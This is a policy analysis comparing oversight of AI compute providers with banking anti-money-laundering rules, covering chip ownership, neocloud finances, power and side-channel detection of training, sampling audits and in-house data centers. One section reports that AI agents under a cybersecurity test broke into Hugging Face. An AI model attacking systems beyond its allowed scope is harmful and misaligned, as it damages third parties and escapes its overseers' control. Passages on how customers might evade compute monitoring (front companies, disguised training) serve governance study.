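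These figures cover who owns chips, not who rents them out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Meta has no cloud business and that Microsoft rents some chips from smaller cloud companies and passes them on to its own customers. Because the banking count includes every small filer, a fairer comparison would include all the companies that rent out AI chips, not only the five largest chip owners. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0* (2025), an industry survey, tracked 209 such companies in November 2025, up from 124 in October 2024. FinCEN still has about 1,600 filers for each of the 209.

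The smaller owners matter because the 2026 remote-access rule has a low threshold. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s in January 2026. If the five largest owners hold 71 percent of that, the others hold the equivalent of about 4.4 million H100s, nearly 6,000 times the amount that triggers the rule. Some of those chips are in China or belong to AI developers, but a supervisor that watched only the five largest owners would still miss many clusters big enough to fall under the rule.

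Many of the newer cloud companies, or neoclouds, have little experience or money. Scott (2026), in *Reliability Tests Crown CoreWeave (NASDAQ*, reports that former cryptocurrency miners and data center landlords have entered the business and some companies have already failed. CoreWeave, one of the most successful, lost $709 million in the third quarter of 2026. The research firm GlobalData expects companies without strong financial backing to merge or sell themselves, according to IT-Online's *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (2026). A supervisor would have to make sure that a failed provider's customer records were preserved and its chips accounted for.

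Some providers also depend heavily on one customer. IT-Online reports that Anthropic committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda in 2026. A provider that lost a contract of that size might not survive. So although concentration makes supervision much easier, it makes providers less willing to act against their largest customers.

Chip makers are another point of control, somewhat like the New York banks that handle other countries' dollar payments. In November 2026, Nvidia told data center operators that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. It is unclear how well the requirement has worked.

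### Physical traces of a large cluster

Stolen money can pass through several banks before the victim notices. FinCEN runs a program that asks foreign financial intelligence units to freeze the proceeds of online fraud. In fiscal 2025, the program received reports of about $363 million in losses. Its partners froze half of that money and returned $95.5 million to victims. The rest had left the banks that handled it, though each bank should still have records of it.

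A large cluster cannot move as quickly as money, and it needs a lot of electricity. The Decoder puts the power needs of the world's AI chips at more than 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's consumption. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI alone had about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for 1.5 million American homes.

Smaller clusters are easier to hide. The analyst at S&P estimated that a cluster at the 2026 threshold, about 758 H100s, would use one megawatt, as much as roughly 800 homes. A warehouse or factory could use that much power without attracting attention. The 29,000 H100s that could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would need about 38 megawatts, enough for 30,000 homes. An electricity company would know about a customer of that size.

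Finding chips in a data center does not show how they got there. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's B300 chips turned up in a data center used by China Telecom, despite American restrictions. Epoch AI's ownership figures leave out smuggled chips, so even a careful public count can miss the chips that export officials most want to find.

Physical traces are most useful before training ends, because the finished model is a file, and its owner can send copies over a network. Training usually takes weeks or months, so officials have more time to act than they would with a payment.

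### What a provider can see of a job

Providers can probably use the usage data they already collect to distinguish large-scale training from inference, but they cannot tell from those data what a model is learning to do. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that a provider could not verify which data a customer used, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. A bank can at least see whom its customer pays, while a training run may involve nobody outside the customer's company.

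Better measurements could reveal more about the type of job. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put a current sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. Their software used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI computing with 97 percent accuracy, even for AI models that were new to it. These readings would be harder for the operator to falsify than reports from the chip's own software.

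*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more pessimistic, warning that power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. That may still be true of readings from a whole building's electricity meter. Gargiulo and Kulp measured one chip millions of times a second, and they have not shown that their method works on other types of chip. The method also missed some training that they had disguised.

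An auditor using such sensors would not need one on every chip. If a tenth of a data center's chips were secretly training a model, a random sample of 44 would include at least one of them 99 percent of the time:

1 − 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.99

An auditor's check of the chips works only if the operator cannot move the job to other chips. The auditor would also need access to the building, and the result would matter only if the customer was not supposed to be training a model.

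*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) suggests catching customers that split their training between providers with private set intersection, a cryptographic method for comparing lists without revealing everything on them. Providers could then learn that a customer near the threshold also rented a lot of computing elsewhere. A customer that used a different front company at each provider would still escape notice.

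Visibility therefore makes it easier than in banking to enforce limits on quantity, but harder to judge a customer's purpose.

### Training a large model is usually lawful

Money laundering depends on an earlier crime, such as fraud or drug trafficking. That crime gives a bank analyst something to look for, even though the analyst does not have to prove it. Most large training runs involve no crime. A report that a company is training an unusually large model may interest the government, but it is not evidence of wrongdoing.

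Rules about particular customers avoid this difficulty. Under the 2026 remote-access rule, officials only need to show that a Chinese company gets more computing than the rule allows without a license, not that it is training a dangerous model. The rule resembles financial sanctions more than money-laundering law in this way, because a bank can violate sanctions by handling a listed person's honestly earned money. The violation is easier to define, but the rule also restricts companies that have done nothing harmful.

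For domestic safety, lawmakers could require developers to report training runs above a certain size or get a license for them. An unreported run would then be a violation, which Heim and colleagues suggest providers could check for. But the check would show only whether the developer had met the reporting or licensing requirement. The law against structuring had a similar weakness, since it let the IRS seize honest shopkeepers' money because of how they deposited it.

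### Fewer events, but each may matter more

Firms sent FinCEN about 26 million currency transaction and suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025. Very large training runs are much rarer. All the computing power OpenAI used at the end of 2025 could have supported about 60 of the 100-day runs described above at once, or about 220 in a year. The real number would be far lower. OpenAI used about half its computing for inference in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

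Officials could examine every very large run by hand, so false alarms would matter less than in banking. But small numbers also make it hard to know whether oversight is working. If inspectors examined a random sample of 30 runs and found no violations, as many as one run in ten could still be breaking the rules:

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

In other words, even with a violation rate of 10 percent, the inspectors would have a 4 percent chance of finding nothing.

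Failing to detect a dangerous training run could also do more lasting damage than failing to detect a laundered payment. Launderers usually have to keep using banks, and one who faces a 10 percent chance of being caught each month has about a 28 percent chance of going a year undetected. A developer needs to finish training a dangerous model only once. Inspectors may get several chances to notice the run while it lasts, but discovering it afterward does little to recover copies of the model.

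Bank rules can be useful even if they catch only a few launderers, but rules meant to prevent even one catastrophic model would have to catch nearly every dangerous training run. That is more feasible because large runs are rare. Most unseen runs would be harmless, and missed payments can also matter enormously. The 9/11 Commission estimated that the plot cost between $400,000 and $500,000, a tiny part of the money that banks handle each day.

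### Developers that own their data centers

A bank can check its customers because it is a separate company, but some AI developers have no separate computing provider to check them. The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates of the computing power that leading developers used in December 2025, in H100 equivalents.

| Developer | H100 equivalents | Main source of chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
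| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | Its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | Its own company |

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI account for about 3.2 million of the 6.1 million total, or 52 percent. The estimates are uncertain, and Meta also rents some computing from other companies, but about half of the computing used by the leading developers in this total probably comes from their own companies. Checks by outside cloud companies would miss most of this in-house computing.

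Egan and Heim left open whether their scheme should cover companies' internal computing. Heim and colleagues argue that it should, so that a developer cannot avoid the rules by not counting itself as a customer. A company can keep records of its own large computing runs, but the employees who check those records would work for executives who want the runs to succeed. Bank of America repeated a test of its monitoring software after the first test produced unfavorable results, which shows why a regulator should not rely on internal checks alone.

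Outside records could help, because electricity companies know how much power a data center uses and chip suppliers know how many chips they have delivered. Even Google, which designs its own AI chips, gets them through Broadcom. These records would show how much computing a company could do but not what it did, so a government would need inspectors inside the company as well.

More AI developers could come to supply their own computing. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are both interested in owning more of it, and that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026. SpaceX, by contrast, is renting some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Those customers then have an outside provider, but one that competes with them and has its own reasons to want to know what they are doing.

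Strict duties on cloud companies could also push developers to buy their own chips, which would make oversight considerably harder than in banking. Heim and Egan wanted controls to disrupt ordinary business as little as possible, partly because the United States benefits when developers stay in the cloud. If anyone who operates a large cluster had to report it, whether or not they rent it out, developers could not avoid checks by buying their own chips.

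### The Hugging Face attack

Identity checks cannot prevent harm by a customer that has identified itself truthfully. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that can carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI found four days later that its agents had probably been responsible.

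A perfect know-your-customer (KYC) check would have approved OpenAI, because it is one of the world's best-known AI developers and had an ordinary reason to run the test. Its usage totals would probably not have raised suspicion either, because 1,200 agents should need only a small part of the computing available to it.

Banks monitor even trusted customers' accounts, partly because customers can lose control of them. A compute provider could similarly watch for attacks coming from a customer's machines without examining the customer's models. Developers would also need to contain their agents and report incidents quickly, which customer checks do not cover. Identity records are more useful after an attack, when investigators have found the machines involved and need to know who was using them.

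### Is computing power a better point of control?

Heim and colleagues consider compute providers a promising place to regulate AI because the most advanced models need so much computing. Recent data support that view for the leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. The five developers in the table used about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power, and Epoch AI thinks the top developers could take a much larger share within a few years. Officials who want to know who is building the most advanced models can therefore focus on a few companies, as long as the rules cover internal computing.

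The opposing view is that dangerous models will not always need so much computing. If training becomes about 2.5 times more efficient each year, as estimated earlier, a developer with the same cluster can do about six times as much after two years. That is less than OpenAI's 17-fold growth in chips, but a smaller developer does not have to catch up with OpenAI to build a model as capable as its older ones. Controls on computing are therefore better at identifying the leading developers than at keeping a particular capability out of reach for long.

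Open weights are a more serious challenge. Weights are the numbers that a model learns during training, and anyone who has them can run or modify the model. Gargiulo and Kulp ran and further trained 17 openly available models on a single H200 chip. The models were fairly small, with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters, so the experiment does not show that one chip is enough for the most capable models. But checks that start at hundreds of chips would miss anyone who rents just one. Providers have more influence over someone who wants to serve a model to millions of people, because that takes many chips even after training.

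Spare capacity could weaken controls too, since a customer whom one provider refuses may find another. There may be little of it now. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, says in Asianet Newsable's *CoreWeave Says Demand Is Outstripping Capacity* that the company has ten times as much qualified demand as available capacity through the end of 2027. He had reason to reassure investors, because CoreWeave's shares had fallen by more than 47 percent in three months.

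Even if Intrator is right, scarcity would not necessarily keep out a customer with money. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, 757 H100s would cost about $13 million a year, and a well-funded company could pay twice that. Heim and Egan also worry that Chinese developers could send many small jobs abroad to free their own chips for training. They suggest that American cloud companies report every six months how much computing they sell to each region. A sudden rise in a region's total could reveal this practice even if every customer stayed below the threshold.

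A fall in demand would make oversight harder. GlobalData warns that a slowdown could cause losses for chip makers, cloud companies and lenders at the same time. Providers would then have more idle chips and large debts, which would put them under pressure to accept customers they might otherwise have refused.
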